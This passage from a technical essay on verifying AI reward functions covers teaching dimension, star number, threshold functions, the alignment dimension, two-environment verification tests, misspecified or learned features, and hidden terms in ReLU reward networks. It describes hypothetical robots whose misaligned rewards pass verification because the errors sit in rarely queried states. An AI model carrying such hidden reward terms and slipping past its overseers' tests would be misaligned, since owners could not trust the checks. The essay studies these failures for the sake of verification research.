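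The rivals in a star set may also differ from the central function on questions outside the set, so the star number can far exceed the teaching dimension. Suppose every robot in the class has exactly one favourite tile, and the owner wants it to be tile 1. Asking about tile 1 is enough to check this. But if a sofa covers tile 1 and the tester cannot ask about it, the other 999 tiles form a star set and the tester has to ask about all of them. The star number allows for the worst selection of questions a tester might be limited to, whereas the teaching dimension assumes there is no limit.

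Hanneke and Yang also use the star number to work out how many answers a learner needs. Their learner chooses questions from a large random pool, always gets correct answers, and may end up with an error rate of ε. Apart from constant factors, the number of answers is at least the largest of these three quantities:

- the smaller of the star number and 1/ε
- the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of questions for which the class contains every combination of answers
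- the logarithm of |H| or of 1/ε, whichever is smaller.

The logarithm is therefore only a lower bound, and a learner needs far more answers than that when the star number is large. With ε = 0.01, learning a cut-off takes on the order of log 100 answers, while learning an interval takes on the order of 100 in the worst case, even though the learner chooses the questions.

### Linear rules with yes-or-no answers

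The k-query test for linear rewards requires numerical answers. Suppose instead that each state is a list of n yes-or-no features, written as zeros and ones, and the robot says only whether a state is acceptable. Its rule is still linear, in that it accepts a state x if the weighted sum w·x is at least some threshold θ. Such rules are called threshold functions, and they are much harder to identify.

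In *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, Anthony (2026) studies the specification number of such a rule, which is the length of its shortest teaching sequence. A state is essential if reversing the rule's answer there, and nowhere else, gives another threshold function. A tester must ask about every essential state, because no other state can distinguish the rule from that other function. For threshold functions, asking about the essential states is also enough to identify the rule. Anthony proves this with geometry very similar to that of the aligned reward polytope. Each answer puts the robot's weights and threshold on one side of a plane, and the essential states are those whose planes form the sides of the remaining region. The other states correspond to redundant rows.

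Suppose a rule uses two features and accepts a room only if it is both dry and well lit. The tester has to ask about three kinds of room: dry and dark, wet and well lit, and dry and well lit. The tester can skip wet, dark rooms because a rule that agreed on the other three kinds but accepted this one would accept rooms with both features or neither, which no weighted sum with a threshold can do. But if the rule depends only on dryness, the tester must ask about all four kinds. Of the 16 yes-or-no functions of two features, 14 are threshold functions. Eight of them require three questions and six require four, for an average of 24/7, or about 3.4.

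For n features, the specification number is at least n + 1, because the region of suitable weights and thresholds lies in n + 1 dimensions and needs at least that many flat sides. Some simple rules attain this minimum. For example, the rule "dry, and either carpeted or well lit" uses three features and takes four questions to verify. The robot should accept a room that is dry and carpeted but dark, and one that is dry and well lit but uncarpeted. It should reject a room that is only dry, and one that is carpeted and well lit but not dry.

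At the other extreme, *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2018) notes that a tester may have to ask about all 2^n states. This happens with the rule that rejects everything. The states are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, and a plane can always slice off a single corner, so every state has a rival rule that accepts only that state. If the rule depends on every feature and no feature ever counts against a state, the tester needs fewer questions in the worst case, at most the binomial coefficient C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋), according to a bound the paper cites.

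With 20 features, the minimum is 21 questions, the milder upper bound is 352,716, and the worst case is 1,048,576. If the robot reported numerical rewards, 20 queries would reveal all 20 weights.

The average over all threshold functions is much lower. Anthony, Brightwell and Shawe-Taylor bounded it by n² in 1995, later work reduced this to 2(n + 1), and Anthony now proves a bound of 2n, or 40 questions for 20 features. In the same paper, Anthony proves that the average is at most log₂|H| in any finite class where each member's essential questions are enough to identify it. The tile class meets this condition. Its one hard member takes 1,000 questions and the other 1,000 members take one each, so the average is just under 2.

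Not every class has this property. Anthony gives a class of five functions on three questions, with the answers 000, 001, 010, 101 and 110. The functions 101 and 110 each have only one rival that differs on a single question, and for both that question is the first. But both functions answer 1 there, so the first question can't tell them apart. Lee and colleagues report that across all finite classes the average can reach the order of √|H| but no higher. An average over targets is of limited use to a tester, who has one particular target to verify.

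### Random questions and the size of the class

A tester who accepts a uniform bound instead of exact verification can ask far fewer questions. Suppose someone draws m questions at random from a fixed source and keeps only the candidates that answer all of them correctly. A candidate that is wrong more than a fraction ε of the time survives with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is less than |H|e^(−εm). This is at most δ if

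m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every surviving candidate then has an error rate of at most ε on new questions from the same source. Section 1 used this bound for 1,000 candidates and 500 pairs of household situations.

The number of samples required grows with the logarithm of the class's size, so even a large class can require relatively few. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about a million candidates (2^20) require about 1,700 samples, and doubling the size of the class adds only 69. But a neural network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. Each of the 16 million bits adds 69 samples, for a total of about 1.1 billion. The number of samples grows in proportion to the number of weights, and language models typically have far more than a million.

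The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a network may predict well with fewer than a billion samples. The calculation treats every setting of the weights as a separate candidate, although many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with their connections, leaves the function unchanged. The calculation also adds up the candidates' chances of surviving by luck as if no two could do so together.

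The tile class shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose the floor has a million tiles and the correct reward has no bonus. The formula then gives about 1,700 questions. But fewer than 100 tiles can each have more than a 1% chance of coming up in a random draw, so only the rivals with bonuses on those tiles can have an error rate above 1%. Replacing |H| with 100 gives about 760 questions, regardless of the number of tiles.

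Exact verification of the same floor takes a million reward queries. The two numbers are so far apart because the guarantees are very different. Each rival is wrong about only one of the million tiles, so if every tile is equally likely to come up, all the rivals easily meet the 1% standard. But a robot with one of these rewards will still abandon its work to sit on the tile its reward gets wrong.

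### Alignment dimension

Since ln|H| is infinite for an infinite class, theorists need other ways to measure such classes. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) propose a measure for choosing good responses from a language model. In their setting, the model writes k responses to each prompt, and the true reward marks each response as good (1) or bad (0). Each response is good with probability at least γ. A learner sees m prompts with all their responses marked, then has to pick a good response from k unmarked responses to a new prompt.

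Given d pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, there are 2^d ways to name a winner in each pair. The class shatters the pairs if, for every one of these ways, it contains a reward that marks all the winners good and all the losers bad. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs, or infinite if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of binary rewards is learnable in their setting exactly when its alignment dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that, with enough responses per prompt and enough training prompts, the learner can make its error rate arbitrarily small, with any confidence short of certainty.

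The paper's lower bound resembles the argument about the tiles. Suppose the learner trains on 1,000 prompts with 10 responses each, the class shatters 400,000 pairs, and a coin toss decides the winner of each pair. The 10,000 training responses involve at most 10,000 of the pairs. If the learner then gets 10 new responses, there is at least a 75% chance that all of them come from pairs it has never seen. The training data contains no information about those pairs, so whichever response the learner picks is bad half of the time. The average error rate is therefore at least 3/8. A class with infinite alignment dimension shatters enough pairs for this argument to apply to any learner, however much data it has.

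If the dimension is finite, the learner can train a comparer, which predicts the better response in a pair, and then run a tournament among k candidates. If the comparer is right about every pair with one good and one bad response, each good response beats all the bad ones. A bad response can beat only other bad ones, so it has fewer wins than any good one, and the winner is good. Apart from constants and logarithms, this takes (k²/ε)(d + ln(1/δ)) training prompts. For the candidates to be likely to include a good response, k must be at least ln(2/ε)/γ. If a fifth of the model's responses are good (γ = 0.2) and ε = 0.01, k is 27.

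Hanneke and colleagues describe an earlier result by Joshi and colleagues that covers only finite classes. It gives an error rate on the order of log|R|/m, where R is the class of rewards and m is the number of training examples. The alignment dimension of a finite class is at most log₂|R|, because shattering d pairs takes 2^d different rewards, and it can be far smaller. In one example, every prompt has two possible responses. The first is always good, and the second may be good or bad independently for each prompt. If there are infinitely many prompts, both the class and its VC dimension are infinite, but the alignment dimension is zero because no reward in the class marks the first response bad. The learner needs no training data because it can pick the first response whenever that is among the candidates, without knowing whether the second is also good.

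The newer bound isn't always better for a finite class, because it includes the factor k² (729 in the example above) and its learner has to see marks for all k responses to each prompt. Joshi and colleagues' learner sees one good response per prompt. Finiteness also guarantees very little in practice. The network with a million 16-bit weights has an alignment dimension of at most 16 million, so it is learnable, but the formula then gives more than a trillion training prompts. As with the finite-class bound, fewer may be enough.

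The theorem also assumes that the true reward belongs to the class and that new prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. It bounds the average error of the chosen responses but doesn't verify a reward function at each state.

### Two environments that verify any reward

A theorem by Brown and colleagues, mentioned in Section 1, seems to contradict the argument about the tiles. It shows that two queries, each in its own test environment, can verify ε-value alignment. The result holds for any reward function, linear or not, and covers infinitely many environments, which may have different actions, transitions and starting points.

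The proof rescales all rewards to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the lowest reward and dividing by the gap between the highest and the lowest. For the owner of the coffee robot, the rug (−10) becomes 0, the study (20) becomes 1, and bare floor (−1) becomes 9/30 = 0.3. The tester then builds environments in which every state except the best and the worst gives the robot the same choice between staying there forever and gambling. The gamble moves it permanently to the owner's best state with probability α and to the owner's worst state otherwise.

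Staying on bare floor is worth 0.3 per step to the owner, and the gamble is worth α per step on average. The owner would stay if α were below 0.3 and gamble if it were above. A robot's choice likewise shows whether its own scaled reward for the floor is above or below α.

The tester sets α slightly below the owner's value for each state in one environment and slightly above it in the other. The margin is ε(1 − γ)/2, the limit per state from Section 1. With a tolerated loss of ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the margin is 0.0005, so the gambles from bare floor lead to the study with probabilities of 29.95% and 30.05%. A robot passes if, in every state, it refuses the first gamble and accepts the second. Its scaled rewards must then all lie within 0.0005 of the owner's. The robot that values the rug no differently from other floors fails because bare floor is worth 0 on its scale,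 so it accepts any gamble that might take it to the study, including the first.

The margin has to be this small because errors accumulate. With γ = 0.99, the discounted weights of all future steps add up to 100, so an error of 0.0005 per step can change the value of a policy by 0.05. The robot might undervalue the owner's best policy by 0.05 and overvalue its own by the same amount, for a total loss of 0.1. On the owner's original scale, where the rewards span 30 points, that is a loss of 3.

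The test is short only when measured by the number of environments. The tester reads 2(|S| − 2) answers, where |S| is the number of states, because every state except the best and the worst needs two. The flat has five states and takes six answers, while the floor with 1,000 tiles takes 1,996. If a rival has a bonus on one of the 998 tiles between the best and the worst, its answers about the other 997 match the owner's, because those gambles never lead to the tile with the bonus. The tester can therefore detect the rival only from the answers about that tile, as follows from the argument about one-state rivals.

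Verification still takes fewer questions than learning. A learner who knows only that a scaled reward lies between 0 and 1 needs about ten gambles per state to narrow it to an interval 0.001 wide, because each gamble halves the interval. A verifier needs only two gambles per state, one on each side of the owner's value.

The proof shows that robots that pass the test are aligned, but some aligned robots fail it. For example, a robot whose scaled reward is wrong by 0.0006 in a single state fails, even though it can never lose more than 0.06 when γ = 0.99.

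The guarantee holds only if the robot is rational and can distinguish a 29.95% chance from a 30.05% chance. Its reward must also vary between states, because the proof divides by the gap between its highest and lowest rewards. The discount factor may differ between environments, but the tester has to set the margin for its largest value. At γ = 0.999, the margin falls to 0.00005.

The tester must also have complete control over the transitions, including the ability to send the robot from any state to the best or worst one with chosen probabilities and keep it there. This is easy in a small simulation but nearly impossible in a house.

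Finally, every environment must have the same states as the test. The guarantee covers any rearrangement of the kitchen, hallway, rug and study, but it doesn't cover adding a cat that the tester left out. The tester therefore has to list every state in advance, which is infeasible for a reward model that scores text. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, and the test requires two answers about nearly every one.

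## When the features are approximate or learned

The linear test works because the tester and the robot compute the same features, and those features express the robot's reward exactly. Brown and colleagues call this the biggest assumption behind their method. The assumption fails if the features fit the reward only approximately, or if the robot has learned its own features that match the tester's in every test state but differ elsewhere.

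### Rewards that are almost linear

Suppose a robot loses 10 points for carrying a full cup close to a laptop, 2 points for carrying an empty one there, and nothing otherwise. The tester describes each state with a constant and two yes-or-no features, "near the laptop" and "cup full". No weighted sum of these fits all four combinations, because the penalty for being near the laptop depends on whether the cup is full. With the best weights, the largest error is still 2 points. This gap between the true reward and the best reward the features can express is called the misspecification. In this section, ε stands for the misspecification, not the loss an owner tolerates.

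Adding a feature for "full cup near the laptop" would eliminate the misspecification, if the tester thought of it. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) trains robots on features of roughly this kind, which depend on context such as how full a cup is or how sharp a utensil is.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, studied how a small misspecification affects learning. Their learner has to pick one of many options, each with d known features, and knows that the rewards are within ε of a linear function of those features. It can query the exact reward of any option. They prove that 4d log log d + 16 well-chosen queries are enough to find an option whose reward is within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best. Neither bound depends on the number of options.

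A tester can use the same procedure, because it estimates the robot's reward for every option to within ε(1 + √(2d)). The tester then compares these estimates with the owner's rewards. With three features (d = 3), the error is at most about 3.4ε.

### Why the error grows with √d

Suppose each feature has a "pure" state in which that feature is 1 and all the others are 0. The tester asks for the rewards of the d pure states and uses the answers as the weights. Because the reward is only approximately linear, each answer can be off by ε. For a state in which every feature equals 1/√d, the tester predicts the reward by adding the weights and dividing by √d. If the d errors all have the same sign, the prediction is off by dε/√d = ε√d. With four features that is 2ε, and with a hundred it is 10ε.

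More generally, a least-squares estimate predicts each reward as a weighted sum of the answers, so the errors in the answers pass into the prediction with the same weights. Good queries keep those weights small. A theorem Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 shows that the best choice of queries keeps the combined error at or below ε√d for every option. That choice may involve up to d(d + 1)/2 different options, so Lattimore and colleagues use a slightly worse one that needs far fewer and raises the bound to ε√(2d).

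Suppose a reward model scores a chatbot's responses from 0 to 1, and a weighted sum of 4,096 known features matches the score to within 0.01. Then ε = 0.01 and d = 4,096, so ε√d is 0.64. With the constants included, the theorem guarantees a response within 1.83 of the best after about 35,000 queries. Any response is already within 1 of the best, so this guarantee is useless. Guaranteeing a response within 0.1 of the best would require the weighted sum to match the score to within about 0.0005.

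More queries don't necessarily help. Lattimore and colleagues also prove that for some sets of features, finding an option within δ of the best takes at least ½exp((d − 1)ε²/8δ²) queries. In the example, this lower bound is more than 10^55 queries for a tolerance of δ = 0.02 and about 390 million for δ = 0.05. For δ = 0.1 it is only 84, which is a weak bound.

The proof of this lower bound adapts an argument by Du and colleagues and uses the tiled floor from the previous section. A space with many dimensions can hold a huge number of vectors that are almost at right angles to one another. Each tile gets a different one of these vectors, with length 1, as its features. If the robot's weights equal the vector for tile 7, its reward is 1 on tile 7 and close to 0 on all the others. A reward with a bonus on tile 7 alone is therefore almost linear, and the same is true for every other tile. With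 2,764 features, this works for a million tiles and a misspecification of 0.2. A learner then needs about half a million queries on average to find the bonus, and a verifier again has to ask about every tile.

The guarantee for average error is much better because the dimension no longer multiplies the misspecification. Lattimore and colleagues note that if the learner trains on n random examples and the test examples come from the same source, the average squared error is on the order of d/n + ε², under reasonable conditions on the features. With 4,096 features, ε = 0.01 and 41 million examples, the typical error is about 0.014, ignoring constants. Rare responses may still have errors many times larger.

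### Features for which the error stays small

The √d is a worst case, and some features avoid it. Suppose each state is a floor made from d materials, and its features are the proportions of each material. The tester asks about the d floors made of a single material. The predicted reward of any other floor is a weighted average of those answers. Each answer has an error of at most ε, so their average does too. Adding the floor's own misspecification, also at most ε, gives a total error of at most 2ε, however many materials there are.

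Lattimore and colleagues turn this idea into a general measure, λ, the largest possible ratio of a weighted feature sum's maximum over the whole environment to its maximum over the queried states. With the best choice of q queries, the error a learner can guarantee lies between ε(1 + λ) and ε(1 + 2λ). For the floors, λ is 1. A tester who knows the features can in principle compute λ before asking the robot anything.

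It also helps if only a few features matter. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, study rewards in which only s of the d weights are nonzero, though the learner doesn't know which. Their algorithm tries every set of s features with a grid of possible weights and discards the candidates that a queried reward contradicts. The final error is a constant multiple of ε, with no factor of √d.

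The number of queries is at most on the order of (1/ε)^s times the number of ways to choose s features from d. For two relevant features out of 4,096 and ε = 0.01, this is about 84 billion. Accepting an error of order ε√s removes most of the dependence on ε and reduces the total to tens of millions. Dong and Yang also prove that the number of queries must grow exponentially with s for the error to grow more slowly than s. A learner who accepts an error of order sε needs only polynomially many queries in s/ε. For ten relevant features and ε = 0.01, this error is 0.1, ignoring constant factors, compared with 0.64 without sparsity.

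These results all assume that someone knows ε, and a tester cannot always find it out.

### Features that agree on every test

The coffee robot's flat has one rug, which is the only white thing in the flat. Suppose the owner's "rug" feature is 1 on rugs, while the robot has learned a feature that is 1 on white surfaces. The owner and the robot both apply a linear last layer with the owner's usual weights, so the robot's learned feature gets a weight of −10.

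The two features agree in every state of this flat, so the robot correctly answers any question about the flat, whether it concerns the reward for a state, values, preferences between routes or actions. The robot even passes an exact test, in which the tester reads its weights and confirms that they satisfy Δw′ > 0.

Then the owner buys a red rug. The robot's learned feature is 0 on the rug, so the robot treats it as ordinary floor and walks across it with the coffee, which leaves the owner 5.67 worse off. In a flat with white tiles, the robot would make the opposite mistake and take long detours around a clean kitchen floor.

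The misspecification is large once both rugs are included. The owner's features do not distinguish them, but the robot values one at −10 and the other at −1. The best single weight for "rug" is −5.5, so ε is 4.5. In the test flat, though, the owner's features fit the robot's reward perfectly, and a tester would measure an ε of zero. More queries in the same flat would not change this. The tester needs either a state where the two features differ or an independent reason to believe they never do.

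### Choosing among several representations

The tester may not know which features the robot uses but have a list of possibilities. *On the Complexity of Representation Learning in Contextual Linear Bandits* (Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2022) studies a learner in a similar position. In each round, the learner sees a situation, chooses an action and receives a noisy reward. It has a set of candidate feature maps, called representations, and knows only that at least one is realizable, meaning that the reward is exactly linear in it. The learner's regret, which is the total reward it loses while learning, grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

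Tirinzoni and colleagues prove that, in the long run, learning with the whole set is never easier than learning with the worst realizable representation in it, and can be arbitrarily harder. In some of their examples, every representation fits the reward and has few dimensions, yet the learner does no better than if it had a separate feature for each pair of situation and action.

This happens because the learner has to guard against rewards it might have faced instead. For every representation and every inferior action, its data must show either that the representation cannot fit the rewards or that the action is inferior under the representation's best fit. The learner needs this evidence even when the actual reward happens to be favourable. In some cases it needs no extra data, because the data it would have collected anyway rules out the wrong representations.

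What the learner knows at the start matters a great deal. *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Papini, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2021) assumes that all M candidate representations fit the reward. Its algorithm's regret is then at most about ln M times what it would be with the best candidate, or about 7 times for a thousand candidates.

Both papers are about learning, but the same difficulty arises in verification. Suppose there are 1,000 tiles and 1,000 candidate representations, each with two features. In representation m, one feature is the owner's reward for the tile and the other is whether the tile is number m. The owner's reward is exactly linear in every representation. If the tester knew which representation the robot used, two reward queries would be enough. Otherwise, the robot's reward could include a bonus on any tile, so the tester has to query all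 1,000.

### Three defences of the linear assumption

Brown and colleagues offer three replies to the worry about features. One is that the features may be the outputs of a deep network, as mentioned in Section 1. This works if the owner and the robot use the same network, nobody changes it afterwards, and the owner's values are linear in its outputs. At most 4,096 reward queries then determine a last layer with 4,096 inputs exactly, however complicated the layers below it are. If the owner's values are only roughly linear in the outputs, the √d problem applies again, with a large d.

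Ordinary training doesn't make the robot's features match the owner's, either. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) builds a robot's reward from an encoder, which turns each state and action into learned features, and a decoder, which turns those features into a number. It notes that learning the encoder from unlabelled trajectories is hard because no explicit supervision specifies which features to preserve. A deep network can represent more reward functions, so two independently trained networks are, if anything, less likely to agree.

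Brown and colleagues' second reply is that robots can detect that a feature is missing and ask people for it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) makes progress on a neighbouring problem, in which people teaching a robot arm to carry coffee pay too little attention to a feature such as the distance from a laptop. If a person attends to a feature, its value tends to vary little from one demonstration to the next. The robot compares the observed variation with the variation in simulated behaviour, some of which optimises the feature and some of which doesn't. High variation could mean that the person overlooked the feature or that they don't care about it, so the robot names the doubtful features and asks for more demonstrations.

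In a study with 12 people, demonstrations given after such an explanation raised a normalised reward score by 0.021 on average, while demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The effect is statistically clear but small.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, asks for preferences instead of new demonstrations. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it believed about the neglected ones and chooses questions to learn about them. In simulation, this beat the standard method by 13% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case. But if the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards correct information and has to relearn it.

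Both methods work out which features on a list of candidates need more attention, but they cannot add a feature that nobody listed. Merker and colleagues also describe earlier methods in which a robot checks how well its possible rewards explain what a person does, and flags whatever they can't explain. That could reveal a missing feature, but only if the person's behaviour depends on it in a way that the robot's existing features can't account for. In the flat with the white rug, "white surface" explains everything the owner does, so the robot has no reason to ask about a missing feature.

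The remaining reply, that approximate features can still make a useful test, is fairly strong when the error bound ε is known. Suppose the tester in the coffee robot's flat knows the best-fitting weights, but the robot's real reward for any state may differ from the weighted sum by up to ε. The gaps between the two routes' feature counts, from Section 2, add up to 2.69, so the error in the calculated difference between their values is at most 2.69ε. With the rug at −10, the hallway is better by 5.67, so the test's verdict is correct for any ε below about 2.1. With the rug at −3.8, the hallway is better by only 0.09, so ε must be below 0.033 to guarantee a correct verdict.

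So a tester with rough features can trust the verdict on choices where one option is much better, and should treat choices between nearly equal options as undecided. This doesn't help with the red rug, because the test flat gave an ε of zero. If the tester had known that ε was 4.5, the possible error would have been about 12 and the robot would not have passed.

### The replication with a non-linear reward

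Panigrahi and Patnaik's (2022) replication, *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, also extended the method to gridworlds with a "non-linear feature reward mapping" and reported good results. The phrase places the non-linearity between the features and the reward, but the abstract does not name the function, so the results may not show that the method works without the linear assumption. The abstract also mentions no experiment in which the robot's features differed from the tester's.

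A reward that is non-linear in known features can often be made linear by choosing new features. If the reward depends on the square of a known distance, the tester can use the squared distance as a feature. On a small grid, the tester can even give every cell its own feature. Any reward is then linear, with 81 weights for a 9 × 9 grid, and the proof from Section 2 applies. Giving every state its own feature is impractical when the states are texts or camera images. Good results on gridworlds with known features are therefore not evidence about the robot that has confused rugs with white surfaces.

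### Asking the robot for its reasons

A tester might catch that robot by asking it why the rug has a reward of −10. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) builds a verification method on such questions. The tester picks a state and asks the robot to explain its reward there. The robot returns the reward and a score for how much each feature contributes to it. If the tester rejects the explanation, the robot offers one from another reward function that fits its training data. The tester then says which explanation is closer to the truth, and the robot updates its reward function.

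The paper's main example is a self-driving car whose training data shows drivers stopping for people walking dogs, but never shows a dog alone. Several rewards fit this data, including one for stopping for pedestrians with dogs and the intended one, for stopping for pedestrians or dogs. Asking for the correct action in a training state can't distinguish these two, but asking for an explanation can, because under the wrong reward the feature "dog" gets a low score even when a person is holding the lead.

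For a linear reward w·φ over shared features, one exact explanation is enough. For example, the explanation can give the gradient, the rate at which the reward changes as each feature changes, which is simply w. Some explanation methods report only the size of each feature's contribution and not its sign, which leaves up to 2^d possible rewards for d features. In the dog-walking experiment, explanations without signs were worse than no explanations. The best possible average reward was −2.00. Training with gradient explanations led to −2.01, training without explanations led to −4.19, and training with explanations that lacked signs led to −15.6.

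The white-rug robot would fail this kind of test, even though every rug in the flat is white, if its explanation referred to things the owner understands. Asked about the rug, it would give whiteness a high score and rug texture none. But if it explained its reward in terms of its own learned features, it would answer "−10 for feature two", and the owner would naturally take feature two to be "rug". With a camera image, the inputs that the robot and the owner share are pixels, and a list of important pixels can be hard to judge.

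Mahmud and colleagues also tested non-linear rewards, using a four-layer neural network in two simulated tasks. In a route-planning task where roads with good phone reception also tended to have bad accident records, the best possible average reward was −3.58. Networks trained with ranked gradient explanations averaged −4.41, with a worst case of −4.7. Without explanations, the average was −6.20, with a worst case of −24.0. The improvement is large, but the single-explanation proof doesn't extend to these networks, because a network's gradient can change from one state to the next. The test states also came from the training data, so a network could produce a good explanation in each of them and still compute its reward differently in other states.

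## Why queries miss errors in a neural reward

A small neural network can compute the reward an owner wants in nearly every state and a very different reward in the few others. Queries rarely test those states, and the number needed to be sure of finding them can grow exponentially with the number of network inputs.

The simplest examples use ReLU (rectified linear unit) neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x, subtracts a threshold b, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. It therefore computes σ(w·x − b), where σ(z) = max(z, 0). A network with one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of many such neurons.

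Suppose a robot's reward depends only on its position x along a ten-metre hallway. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an example with three neurons:

σ(x − a) + σ(x − a − δ) − σ(2x − 2a − δ).

This function is zero everywhere except between a and a + δ, where it rises to a small peak and falls back. If the robot's reward includes a large multiple of it, the robot has a reason to stay at one spot in the hallway. Finding a bump one centimetre wide takes about 1,000 evenly spaced queries, and a narrower bump would fit between those. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any finite set of queries on a line segment, there are two different ReLU networks, each with three hidden neurons, that give the same answers to all of them. These bumps are a neural version of the one-tile rivals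 in Section 3.

### A linear reward with a hidden term

Queries can easily miss an error confined to a region that contains almost none of the states. Such a region has to be narrow if the reward has only one input, but it can be fairly wide in every direction if the reward has many.

Dong, Yang and Ma (2022), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, use this fact to hide a second term inside a linear reward. Their states are points on the unit sphere, so each state is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1. The reward of a state x is

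(1/64) θ₁·x + α max(θ₂·x − 31/32, 0),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are directions (vectors of length 1) and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the reward is linear. If α is 1, the second term adds a bonus in states where θ₂·x is above 31/32, which are the states within a distance of 1/4 from θ₂. Three hidden neurons are enough to compute this. One produces the bonus and the other two produce the linear term, because z = max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0).

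The linear term is never more than 1/64, while the bonus reaches 1/32 at θ₂. A robot with α = 1 therefore usually prefers a state near θ₂ over the state the owner likes best. If the owner's reward is the linear term alone and θ₂ is at right angles to θ₁, the robot's favourite state gives the owner only about 1/64 of the best available reward.

To a tester who checked random states, the robot's reward would almost certainly look perfectly linear. The misspecification from the previous section would appear to be zero, although near θ₂ it is large compared with the linear term.

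### Counting the hidden directions

In a space with many dimensions, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to any given one. By a standard bound, at most a fraction exp(−dt²/2) of the points on the unit sphere in d dimensions have an inner product of t or more with a given direction.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 instead of 31/32, which makes the hidden region much larger and the tester's job easier. If the tester queries the reward of a state x and it matches the linear reward, the answer rules out only the directions θ₂ whose inner product with x is above 0.5. By the same bound, these make up at most exp(−d/8) of all directions, so ruling out every direction takes at least exp(d/8) queries. That is about 268,000 for d = 100 and about 10^54 for d = 1,000. If the tester knew that the reward was linear, d queries would be enough.

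The real numbers are higher than these lower limits. With the paper's cut-off of 31/32, the same formula gives more than 10^20 queries at d = 100. The difficulty comes from the number of inputs, since the formula gives only 4 queries at d = 10 and a cut-off of 0.5.

At d = 100, a tester who makes 1,000 reward queries rules out less than 0.4% of the possible hidden directions. Comparisons between two states are only slightly better. The hidden term can affect a comparison only if one of the two states is in the hidden region, so the tester still needs at least 134,000 comparisons.

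Statistical guarantees avoid this problem because they allow rare errors. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, for ReLU networks with L layers and q weights, a number of random queries proportional to Lq ln q is enough to ensure, with high probability, that every network that agrees with the target on those queries has a small average error. A robot whose reward has a hidden term can easily meet this guarantee. At d = 100, its reward is wrong in fewer than four states in a million, but the robot will still head for one of them if it can.

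### Why adaptive questions don't help until one hits

As long as every query misses the hidden region, the answers are the same as the linear reward would give, so the tester's next query doesn't depend on θ₂. An adaptive test is therefore a fixed list of queries until one hits the region, and the count above applies to it.

Dong and colleagues extend this argument to every possible algorithm. They take a single-neuron reward and choose a large set of possible directions for it, spaced so that no state gets a positive reward under more than one of them. If an algorithm makes at most half as many queries as there are directions, then for at least one direction, the probability that every query returns zero is at least one half. The number of directions that can be spaced this way grows exponentially with d.

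The theorem about the formula with α covers a narrower case, that of an optimistic learner. At each step, this learner chooses the state that would be best under the most favourable reward consistent with what it has seen. Even if the true reward is linear, the learner has to visit the neighbourhood of each possible θ₂ in turn, because a bonus might be there. This takes on the order of 2^d steps. A tester faces the same difficulty with a perfectly aligned robot, because the tester's hypothesis class includes robots with a hidden term, even though this robot has none.

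Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2026) point out in *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* that once a learner has found one input where a neuron's output isn't zero, it can find more by querying nearby inputs. About d more queries then determine the neuron, ignoring logarithmic factors.

If the robot is rational and can go anywhere, the tester could find the error immediately by asking which state it most prefers, and the robot would name one near θ₂. This works only if the robot has already found the best state under its own reward, and finding that state is computationally hard in general when the reward is a neural network. A robot that hasn't found it yet will name the owner's favourite state and pass the test.

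### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced a measure called the eluder dimension, which describes how long a class of functions can keep surprising someone who asks about it. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, define it as follows. Fix a target function f* and a tolerance ε. Find the longest sequence of questions x₁, …, x_m for which the class contains functions f₁, …, f_m such that, for every i,

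|f_i(x_i) − f*(x_i)| > ε and Σ_{j<i} (f_i(x_j) − f*(x_j))² ≤ ε².

The first condition means that f_i clearly differs from the target on the new question, and the second means that it nearly matches the target on all the earlier ones. The eluder dimension is the greatest length m over all targets in the class and all tolerances of at least ε. Summing over the later questions as well as the earlier ones would give a version of the star number from Section 3. That condition is stricter, so the eluder dimension is never smaller than the star number.

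For a linear reward with d features, at most d questions can be surprising if the answers are exact. This is because exact answers about earlier states already determine the reward of any state whose features are a weighted sum of theirs. For a tolerance of ε and weight vectors of length at most R, Li and colleagues give a bound on the order of d log(R/ε), which is tight up to constant factors.

For a single ReLU neuron with inputs of length at most 1, the eluder dimension is at least (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R now limits the combined size of the weights and threshold. With d = 100, R = 2 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 5^50, or about 9 × 10^34. The linear bound for the same values is about 300, ignoring constants.

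The proof uses a large set of unit vectors whose pairwise inner products are at most 1 − ε. For each vector u in the set, the neuron max(u·x − (1 − ε), 0) outputs ε at u and zero at every other vector in the set. If the target reward is zero everywhere, a tester could therefore check every vector except u and still miss the error at u. The sphere has room for at least (1/2ε)^(d/2) such vectors.

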